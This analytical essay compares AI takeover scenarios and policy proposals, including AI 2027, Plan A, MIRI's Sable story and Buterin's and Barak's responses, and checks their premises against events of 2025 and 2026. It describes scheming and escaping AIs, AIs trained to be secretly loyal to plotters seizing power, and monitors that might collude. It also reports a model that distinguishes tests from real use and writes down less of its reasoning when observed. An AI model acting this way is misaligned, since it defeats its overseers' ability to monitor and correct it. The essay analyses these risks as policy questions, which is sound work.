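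*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study by the research organisation Forethought, supports part of the worry. It finds that AIs able to automate all of AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, without any new chips. They would be slowed by a fixed stock of chips, which limits how many experiments they can run at once, and by the time needed to train each new model, which could be months. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training in the past, and could do so again. However, the study assumes a fixed amount of compute, not a small one, and a company with a million chips that buys no more is in a much better position than one with 2,800.

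*AI 2027* raises the subject only in a box about verifying treaties. The box says that small secret datacentres couldn't compete with large monitored ones, because AI research depends on compute. It expresses less confidence in a complete ban on using AI chips, which in the long run would favour whichever country was better at smuggling and spying.

Plan A addresses the danger directly, but readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether it does enough. One argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that the plan does nothing to stop this. This critic wants governments to treat AI research somewhat as they have treated radar and nuclear weapons. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing a dangerous discovery would be a crime. Google published the design behind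 today's language models for anyone to use, and the critic thinks this kind of sharing has driven most technological progress over the past 200 years.

Other readers called this criticism overstated. Plan A would ban research that governments consider unsafe and steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as large collections of training tasks or software built around particular chips. The critic replied that the plan still lacks the strongest restraint, a penalty for sharing findings with other researchers.

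Keeping AI research secret also has problems. The critic's scheme would place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, so both governments would learn of any breakthrough. One reader asked what would then stop either government from running the new AI in secret. The critic had no real answer and expected human extinction within about three years if that happened, but still thought secrecy was worthwhile for the delay it would bring. The AI Futures Project is open to stricter rules if governments ever have the will for them, but worries that secret research would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

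The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says governments could have companies publish all their research, publish an edited version, keep it secret, or stop the research. The plan recommends full publication, mainly because outside researchers could then check the companies' arguments that their models are safe. It concedes that algorithms will probably reach secret projects as a result.

Plan A therefore does something to guard against an algorithmic breakthrough, but whether it does enough depends on how discoveries happen. One reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If so, a small laboratory is unlikely to find the crucial idea, and regulators can concentrate on the large ones. If the crucial idea is mostly theoretical, limits on training runs won't stop someone from having it, and Plan A's publication rule will spread it. The plan's many new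 datacentres would then add to the danger, because the breakthrough would arrive in a world with far more chips to run it on. One reader who had doubted that a better algorithm alone could do much changed their mind on realising that Plan A builds up chips while holding algorithms back.

Protecting model weights does not help against this route, because it relies on a public idea that nobody needs to steal. A race could speed up the discovery or lead governments to keep it to themselves. Among the slowdowns, Plan S comes closest to addressing the problem because it bans algorithmic research.

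### People who use AI to seize power

If a president or chief executive used obedient AIs to seize power, a person would still be in charge, so this wouldn't strictly be an AI takeover. But nearly everyone else could lose control just as permanently. The new ruler would also depend on AIs as soldiers, police and advisers, and would be helpless if those AIs turned out to be misaligned.

*AI 2027* thoroughly covers how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. In the slowdown ending, a few members of OpenBrain's new leadership fantasise about taking over the world, and a long box explains how they might do it. A small group of executives and security staff could train the AIs to be secretly loyal to them and have those AIs build the next generation in the same way. In time, secretly loyal AIs would be working throughout the government and the army. Alternatively, if the company's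 rules require the AIs to obey the chief executive, he could openly order them to make their successors loyal to him, which would probably be legal.

The box then describes two ways the plotters could take power. An army of drones and robots could carry out a coup once it was stronger than the human army. Or the plotters could use superhuman political advice to win allies and elections while their AIs gave rivals subtly bad advice.

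In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, no leader tries to use the AIs to seize power. Some have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain also returns to models that think in English, which makes it much harder to hide an AI's secret loyalty. The Oversight Committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AIs' rules, and lets each member read everyone else's conversations with the AIs. These safeguards help protect the members from one another, but they give the public less protection from the committee.

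*AI 2027* has a chapter called "Tempted by Power" and two long boxes on who would end up ruling. That makes it hard to agree with Gyges's complaint that the story buries the most important news, that a company might be able to take over the world. The plot does leave open who would rule, and the second box gives reasons why the committee might or might not return power to Congress and the public. 80,000 Hours is more definite and describes the story's alternative to extinction as "an irreversible concentration of power".

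Several measures that help against misaligned AI make this route easier. For example, the President's transfer of chips to OpenBrain keeps the company ahead of DeepCent but also puts half the world's AI compute under one small group. Strict security shuts out spies and also outsiders who might notice a hidden loyalty. A race justifies the secrecy and gives leaders a reason to build the robot army. Aschenbrenner's government project has the same weakness.

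The slowdown is the exception because OpenBrain stops using neuralese. It does this to catch misaligned AIs, but people who can read a model's thoughts can also see whom it is loyal to. A slowdown that only stopped new training and left existing models unreadable would not have this benefit.

Plan A does more to prevent a power grab than the other two texts. Axios reports that its slower pace is meant partly to ease the concentration of power in countries as well as companies. The publication rule is one of the plan's main defences. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a government can't easily train a secret loyalty into a model if the research is public. But the same rule would make a dangerous algorithm available to anyone with a few thousand chips. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether a coup is a greater worry than a breakthrough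 on modest hardware.

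## Does the favoured policy select the danger, or the danger the policy?

The plot of *AI 2027* depends mainly on the four policy hooks, while secret projects on modest hardware and gradual dependence on AI have minor roles. This pattern has three plausible explanations, all of which may be partly true.

Scenario writers may have started with a policy and picked dangers that it would prevent. A writer who wants a treaty on chips has a reason to describe an AI that needs giant datacentres and to leave out one that would run on a few thousand chips.

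They may instead have started with the danger, and come to favour slowing down because of it.

Alternatively, the story form may explain which dangers these scenarios depict. A readable story needs a small cast, events with dates, and a moment when someone has to choose. This makes it easier to write about a committee meeting than about ten thousand companies that each replace a few employees, however dangerous the combined result.

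### What each explanation predicts

The remedy would probably fit the danger in all three cases, so only other evidence can separate them.

| Evidence | If the policy came first | If the danger came first | If the story form decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of mind | Same remedy, new danger | Same danger, new remedy | No clear pattern |
| Dangers that the remedy makes worse | Missing | Present | Present if they make good scenes |
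| The same authors' notes and essays | Same gaps as the story | Same emphasis as the story | Gaps filled |
| Authors with no remedy to promote | Different dangers | Similar dangers, if they share the beliefs | Similar turning points |

Changes of mind are the most informative evidence on this question because they are hard to fake. A writer who wants to look fair can add a danger that doesn't suit their favoured policy to a scenario, but can't alter what they published years earlier.

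On this test, the AI Futures Project seems to have started with the danger. Misaligned AI built in a hurry is the main threat in both *AI 2027* and Plan A, but the proposed remedy has kept changing. The team added a crash programme for verification technology when its first idea for a treaty failed, and Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies before it approaches China.

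Kokotajlo was also writing about AI in this way before the project existed. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, later drew on for its own scenarios. CFG describes it as following compute growth, algorithmic advances and institutional incentives. The story shows that he already expected compute to drive progress, but because it stops in 2026, before any takeover, it gives little evidence of which ending he feared.

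*AI 2027* also treats the power of OpenBrain's leaders as a danger, and its more hopeful ending makes that danger worse because the transfer of chips gives them more power. An author who only wanted to promote a slowdown would have done better to leave that out. On the other hand, the boxes and footnotes cover several dangers that the plot neglects, as one would expect if the narrative form had kept them out of the plot.

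### Causes that somebody can control

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone offers a theory of why campaigners prefer some causes to others. People put up with many hardships because they regard them as fate. A hardship becomes a political problem when someone persuades others that human actions cause it and could therefore prevent it. Most people treat drought as nobody's doing, for example, so campaigners who want a government to act on it first have to connect it to something people do.

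Stone distinguishes four kinds of cause: accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* uses hurricanes as an example of accidental causes and companies that choose higher profits over controlling pollution as an example of intentional ones. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate action with a harmful result that nobody wanted. A mechanical cause works through a go-between, such as a machine or an obedient official, that carries out someone else's will.

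In these terms, the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese agents is intentional, so the United States has someone to blame and something to guard. Agent-4's goals are inadvertent, because OpenBrain trains the model deliberately but does not mean to produce a schemer. Inadvertent causes suggest carelessness, which governments often respond to with inspections and licences.

A highly efficient algorithm that anyone might discover looks more like an accident. The critic of Plan A who wanted to criminalise sharing such discoveries was, in effect, turning the accident into something a government could control. The danger would be the same, but researchers who publish would be responsible for it.

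Stone also recognised complex causes, in which many people and institutions contribute to a harm and none could stop it alone. She thought such causes were of little use to campaigners. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a danger of this kind, since no single company's restraint would prevent it.

Stone (2002), quoted in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), calls conflicts over causal stories "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". She describes each side as trying to get its own account adopted as the guide to policy. This is more careful than saying that advocates choose convenient causes. A successful account also identifies who should fix the problem. If the danger is Chinese espionage, the security services are the obvious choice, and if it is careless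 training, regulators are.

None of this implies that the winning account is false, or that its supporters chose their policy first. Someone who sincerely discovers a danger has the same reason as a lobbyist to stress the part that a government could control. In an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, people call a mosquito bite the cause of malaria partly because they can do something about mosquitoes, though the bite is only one of the conditions for catching the disease. Mosquitoes still transmit malaria, even if people single them out for a practical reason.

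The theory therefore explains why texts addressed to governments contain policy hooks, but it can't be used to distinguish an honest warning from a convenient one. It also fits *AI 2027* awkwardly, since its authors deny that they were advocating anything. If only advocates needed controllable causes, *AI 2027* should have fewer policy hooks than Plan A, yet all four play a large part in it. Either advocacy influenced the authors without their noticing, or these events are in the story for another reason, such as that the plot needed them or that AI development is likely to go this way.

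### Asking every text the same questions

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups with different views of AI risk by applying the same questions to one text from each. The texts are *The Problem* by MIRI, which fears human extinction; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms such as discrimination.

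They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, whether AI continues earlier technological progress or breaks with it, and how much room people have to change course. They concluded that each of the three texts treats the future as more or less fixed unless readers accept the remedy it proposes. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is research led by the communities that technology affects.

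Stone's theory predicts this, but it also partly results from how the texts were chosen. Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for groups that publish manifestos, and people write manifestos to promote a remedy. With one text per group, it is also impossible to separate a movement's views from one author's habits. The four headings do not cover which dangers a text leaves out or when its author adopted the remedy.

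MIRI and DAIR both think that people should sometimes refuse to build a technology, but MIRI's reason is extinction and DAIR's is injustice. Although the two refusals differ greatly in scale, they count against the simple explanation that a writer's favoured policy determines which danger they emphasise. Wanting to stop a technology evidently doesn't commit a writer to one particular danger.

Their method is still useful with different questions. For AI takeover scenarios, the relevant questions are what the danger is, which event decides the outcome, and what the author wants done. The comparison also needs texts whose authors had no remedy to promote.

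### Other remedies, other turning points

**An international halt.** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a story about an AI called Sable. Boaz Barak summarises it in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Sable develops a desire to escape, manipulates its own training to strengthen that desire, and gets copies of itself out. It then creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to the physical world. It uses these to become more intelligent, and its robots and nanotechnology eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

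In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the turning point is Sable's escape, and no committee reviews the evidence beforehand. A halt suits this story, because if nobody will get a useful warning, people have to stop before they build the AI. This is probably the clearest case of the danger coming before the policy, although the fit alone could suggest that they designed the story around the halt. MIRI spent many years on technical alignment research and began campaigning for a halt only in the 2020s, when it had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. Its account of the danger changed much less than its remedy.

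In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry mainly about a state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, though they also discuss terrorists and loss of control. The decisive event is a bid for dominance that comes close enough to success to alarm rival states, which can then sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, at worst, by bombing datacentres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage should deter anyone from trying, and call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists.

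Aschenbrenner expects the same attacks on datacentres, but he treats them as a risk that his government project has to survive, while *Superintelligence Strategy* treats them as a safeguard. The two agree that such attacks are likely but disagree about whether the threat of them would keep the peace. Both texts are arguments without a continuous plot, so the needs of a story can't explain why both give chips, theft and the race a central place.

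**Spreading defensive technology.** Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo and colleagues let the leading AI become almost godlike while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. In their scenario, medicine cures cancer and perhaps ageing by 2029. He says that if technology moves that fast, people should also have much better protection against the bioweapons that kill them in mid-2030.

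He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That is true of measles only near the top of his range, because one case typically infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. After a tenfold cut, each case would still infect more than one other person, so the disease would keep spreading.

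Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, however. An AI that already holds a strong position could lose a lot if an attack even partly failed, so a good chance of failure might deter it. He says this requires that local authorities the AI doesn't control run physical security, that the AI can't hack all of their systems at once, and that people still want to defend themselves. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most of these conditions aren't met. Agent-5 has advised senior officials for years by then, and the strongest Chinese AI is its ally, so humanity has no comparable AI on its side to install defences such as air filters.

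Buterin thinks the outcome depends on whether independent defences exist before one AI pulls far ahead. He wants to spread AI and defensive technology widely, and to give people AIs that run on their own devices and help them resist manipulation. It seems dangerous to him to race to give one well-meaning country or company control, because nobody could resist if its AI turned out to be misaligned.

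His remedy may have come first. He had promoted defensive technology since 2023, before *AI 2027* appeared, and the gap he found in the scenario is exactly the one his remedy would fill. But he was already worried about concentrated power in 2023, so his concern about the danger may be just as old. He also supports measures from the other side of the debate, including a slower pace and a treaty on the most advanced hardware, even though he thinks the treaty could do harm if armed forces obtained an exemption and continued in secret.

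**Keeping AI widely available.** Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, though he writes only for himself. He sorts bad futures into five overlapping groups: catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, a few people taking power, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of many smaller failures with no single cause. He guesses that a bad future would most likely be a hot mess.

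Barak thinks that scheming of the Agent-4 kind is possible but less likely than it used to seem. Current models cheat, cut corners and overstep, but their failures are usually related to the task they were given. They rarely pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. Barak calls this bounded misalignment, and his remedies depend on it. For example, developers can catch more failures by adding AI monitors only if the AIs don't conspire with one another.

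He expects careful monitoring to reveal scheming if it appears. If researchers later found that the monitors were conspiring, his response would test whether his remedy follows from the danger. If it does, he ought to give up such monitoring.

Barak also sketches how a hot mess might end. The public blames AI for job losses, and the backlash slows datacentre construction. Companies reserve their scarce compute for the most profitable customers. After terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack, the American government panics and restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

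Barak defines the hot mess as a disaster without a single decisive event, but when he tells his example as a story, it includes two, a panicked restriction and a possible first strike. He could have listed the same pressures without either event, so his policy views don't conflict with the story form here, and the example is good evidence that the form matters.

Barak also opposes the restriction elsewhere in the essay. He wants powerful models to stay widely available, with close monitoring, and in his sketch, withdrawing them leads towards war. His employer sells access to such models, which is a reason to treat his argument with some caution. But the essay isn't simply a case for selling them, because he warns that measures against one danger can increase another, lists a verified pause among the options worth considering, and admits that trying to keep misalignment shrinking as AI improves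 could fail.

| Text | Main danger | Decisive event | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Misaligned superintelligence | The AI escapes | International halt |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state seeking dominance | Its project comes close to success | Threat of sabotage, control of chips and weights |
| Buterin | One AI far ahead of everyone's defences | It pulls ahead before defences spread | Widely shared defensive technology |
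| Barak | Many failures that add up | In his example, a panicked restriction and then a first strike | Monitoring, resilience, wide access |

In these texts, the remedy depends more on the event that decides the outcome than on the danger. The race ending of *AI 2027* and the story of Sable both finish with a misaligned superintelligence killing almost everyone. But in *AI 2027* people get a warning and a vote, so slowing down at the right moment can save them. Sable's makers get neither, so only an earlier halt would have helped. Buterin starts from the same attack as the race ending and asks why nobody was ready for it.

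These choices depend on the factual question of how much warning people will get, and a writer can have good reasons for an answer before thinking about policy. But nobody knows the answer, and a writer has to assume one to tell the story. A preference for some policy could therefore influence the turning point much more easily than it could influence the danger.

### Scenarios with no plan to defend

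The UK government and CFG have each published scenarios to help officials think about several possible futures. Neither wrote its scenarios to show that one plan would work, which makes them a useful comparison.

CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer leads or many compete.

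The two axes are based on a longer list of factors. CFG first identified 25 that could change major decisions, such as where investors put billions or what an international agreement contains. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and removed others that mostly acted through them or followed from them. Each could be true or false in a given future, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the results with 20 outside experts.

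Four of the nine factors would be familiar to readers of *AI 2027*: a narrow American lead over China, a developer at least a year ahead of all others, a government-backed race between the two countries, and a binding international agreement to restrict advanced AI. CFG makes policy recommendations in the wider study, but it didn't build the scenarios to support a particular one. This weakens the explanation that such events appear only because an author wants a treaty.

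CFG left security against theft out of its final nine because it thought that security mattered mainly through its effect on China's progress and on the spread of powerful models. It also dropped job losses, which it treated as a result of more capable AI. Both decisions are reasonable ways to keep the list short. But treating job losses only as a result makes the scenarios less likely to explore how people without work might lose their influence over governments, which is where Kulveit and colleagues' route to takeover begins.

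CFG also left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. It is unusually open about this omission, and explains that it left the possibility out "not because it is unlikely". Futures with misuse seemed more relevant to policy, and the team wanted a manageable number of futures. CFG therefore chose the danger for its relevance to policymakers, although it had no preferred remedy to promote.

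The filtering of the 512 combinations was also inexact. In CFG's list of factors, a narrow American lead means less than a year, but in one of its rules for discarding combinations it means at least a year, so another team would have trouble reproducing the selection. The outside experts did improve the selection. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after their comments it added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

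Like *AI 2027*, CFG's scenarios also proceed year by year and feature fictional companies. In the plateau scenario, a company called FrontierAI gambles in early 2027 on a training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors lose interest. In the other, it succeeds, a competitor soon publishes a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards. A single large training run again separates a good future from a bad one, but nobody votes on it, and the result depends on how well the method works. A story apparently needs a turning point, but it doesn't have to be a government's decision.

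The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that British officials developed in 2023. For the original set, the officials chose five factors that were both very important and very uncertain. Taking the two extremes of each factor gave 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed.

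The 2026 version has six factors: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, whether it replaces workers, and how far countries cooperate. Labour displacement became a separate factor after reviewers pointed out that AI could be widely used without causing job losses. CFG had removed job losses from its main list, so the two teams treated the same subject in opposite ways, though neither had a plan to defend. Their rules for choosing factors explain this better than their politics do. Job losses met the British rule because they are important and uncertain, but failed CFG's because they follow from other changes.

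The British officials also ask how much autonomy people will give to AI, and they list dependence on AI among the risks that could cause serious harm even without dramatic technical progress. They therefore come closer to describing a gradual loss of human influence than the plot of *AI 2027* does. But their fastest scenario, Take-Off, combines misaligned AI, widespread job losses and a race in which developers neglect safety. People who were not trying to promote a slowdown evidently find the combination at the centre of *AI 2027* plausible.

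Their method has limitations too. The scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against them, but this means that no scenario shows British policy working or failing. The security factor covers both whether AI stays under control and whether criminals misuse it, so a future with controlled AI and widespread criminal misuse could get the same score as one with uncontrolled AI and little misuse. The scenarios also end in 2030, which leaves little room for a loss of influence that takes decades.

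CFG and the Government Office for Science both decline to say how likely their scenarios are. That keeps officials from preparing only for the most likely one, but readers can't use either set to judge whether *AI 2027* gives the race too much attention. Even if one or two scenarios in a set of five include a race, that proportion is not an estimate of how often races would happen.

### Overlapping authors and missing drafts

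The sample is small and not random. It consists of nine texts: the three long accounts, the four tied to other remedies, and the two exploratory sets. The four tied to other remedies are useful because their authors want different things, so it isn't surprising that their remedies differ.

The nine texts are also not fully independent. Four people worked on both *AI 2027* and Plan A. Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, and Barak compares several of his dangers with existing scenarios, so their choice of events partly reflects what they had read. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on CFG's drafts, and CFG used the compute forecasts from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for most of its own. If the same people contributed to two texts, finding a race with China in both is little more informative than finding it in one.

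The British set is the best check on this, because officials wrote its first version in 2023, before *AI 2027* existed, and have kept broadly the same uncertainties since. That version already included competition between countries and the possible loss of control over AI. This supports the view that these dangers didn't become part of the debate because of one group's policy aims, though British officials and American forecasters may have read many of the same researchers.

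The discarded drafts of *AI 2027* could help to decide between the three explanations. Suppose one draft had people lose their influence gradually, with no scheming AI. If the authors noted that this seemed unlikely, it would suggest that their beliefs about the danger determined which scenario they published. A note that the draft was dull to read would suggest that the narrative form did, and a note that officials could do nothing with it would suggest that policy did. CFG published its reasons for discarding futures, and in the case of openly available models the reason was usefulness to policymakers.

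## How do the four hooks compare with events of 2025 and 2026?

Recent events give some evidence of whether the four hooks (compute, theft, the race and a slowdown) are realistic. No AI takeover has occurred, so events can test the stories' premises, such as that AI speeds up AI research or that rivals are close behind, but not their endings.

### Training runs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wanted at least six more weeks for security and alignment work. He was not responding to a particular incident, and he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

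The delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. He explains that Anthropic's researchers and their AI assistants can keep improving the algorithms in the meantime, so the run starts later but with better algorithms. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

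Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him arguing that even this short wait stops a new model from immediately improving the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping to the rule throughout the intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such a law to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

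The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and interrupts AI's work on its successors. These results are modelled, not measured, but they suggest that intervening in a large training run is ineffective if other research can continue. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research.

A lasting slowdown in compute growth could matter far more than one late run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and algorithms improve at a rate of

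d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute that goes into experiments, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experimental compute also grow together, then

growth rate of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so nearly half the benefit of extra compute comes through better algorithms.

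In the model, if compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests.

The model depends on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, so the model can't be used to argue that one won't happen. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, but including millions of automated researchers might change it a lot. The supporting evidence is also limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with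 the logarithm of training compute, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since looked for automated research inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

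Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If progress sped up but the growth of training compute did not, the proportional rule fails unless experimental compute grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experimental compute would have grown faster, because a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it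 by 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%, and that limits on research compute are therefore a better policy than METR's figure would suggest.

On either reading, AI is already speeding up AI research, as all three long accounts assumed. The disagreement is about whether a government could slow that down by controlling chips.

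### Weight theft

Some people suspect that thefts like that of Agent-2 are already happening. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is taking weights from American companies, but he doesn't describe a specific case. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190* mentions that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug. Spying by insiders is evidently a real problem, but this incident doesn't show that anyone copied a model.

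Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to have delayed a training run over it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company's stock market filing of 26 October already disclosed the delay and linked it to protecting the weights from theft.

Capabilities also spread without theft. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, or buy similar training data for less. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. The difference of about seven months includes any benefit from stolen secrets, so it isn't an estimate of distillation alone.

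Some users reach American models through intermediaries. In a discussion of China, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions military secrets leaking into Claude through proxy routers, which pass on other people's requests. Rodriguez explains in *China's AI runs on American chips* that most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download.

| How capabilities spread | What the recipient gets | Would guarding the weights prevent it? |
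|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model, even if unreleased | Yes, if the security works |
| Training on a rival's outputs | An imitation of some of its abilities | No |
| Resold or disguised access | Use of the model but not the model itself | No |
| Open release | The whole model, free to modify | No |

A rival can therefore stay six months behind without theft, which weakens the case for the stories' emphasis on spies. But apart from theft, every method in the table requires the developer to release the model or sell access to it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 to itself, so DeepCent can't question it and learn from the answers. If companies increasingly keep their best models for internal research, theft will matter more, and the experience of 2026 will be a poor guide to how rivals keep up.

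### The race

*AI 2027* was close on how far China would lag, but it gave China too much compute and OpenBrain too little American competition.

| | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's distance behind the leader | 6 months in mid-2026, 2 months in August 2027 | About 6.5 months |
| American compute compared with Chinese | About 5 times as much in 2027 | About 16 times as much |
| Leader's distance ahead of other American companies | About 6 months in July 2027 | Rarely more than a few months |

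The first two figures for 2026 come from Rodriguez, who bases the gap in ability on dozens of tests. The third comes from Amodei, as WPXI reports. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

A country can partly make up for a shortage of chips by pooling them, as China does in *AI 2027*. With a ratio of 16 to one, even a pooled Chinese project would have far less compute than the leading American company, unless the American total were spread across many companies.

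Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) judged in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace in AI development, and that only five companies had been able to pay for a leading model. A company that stops alone is therefore likely to lose its position to an American rival before a Chinese one. That makes domestic regulation more useful than it looks in *AI 2027*, where the main argument for continuing is competition from DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company.

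Slowing down may also shrink the lead over China less than the stories suggest. The earlier calculation for the committee assumed that the rival keeps a steady pace, but if China depends on following American models, it will slow down when American companies do. If losing the American example cut China's pace in half, for instance, a lead of 6.5 months would last through a complete American halt of 13 months. ChinaTalk gives no such figure, but it concludes that restricting American companies' compute or their use of AI for research would use up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. It expects that delaying model releases would preserve the gap or even widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer recent models to learn from.

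The United States might not slow down even with a comfortable lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China matters more than the measured gap, because people treat Chinese ambitions or resources as if they were finished AI systems. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on leaders recognising that their lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

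### The decision to slow down

Anthropic's delay only loosely resembles the crisis vote in *AI 2027*. The fictional committee has to consider a suspect model and a close rival. Anthropic decided alone, did not suspect a particular model, and continues to use the models it has. Its choice is evidence that a leading company will voluntarily give up a little time, but it is almost no evidence of what the company would do if stopping meant losing first place.

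Outsiders also have trouble verifying the delay because, as the blog Tech Trenches notes, they didn't see the original start date and won't see the new one. The blog's author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk.

OpenAI faced a choice more like the committee's. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the company found its model Astra extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Astra could tell a test from real use about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned someone was reading. OpenAI released Astra after the testers told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

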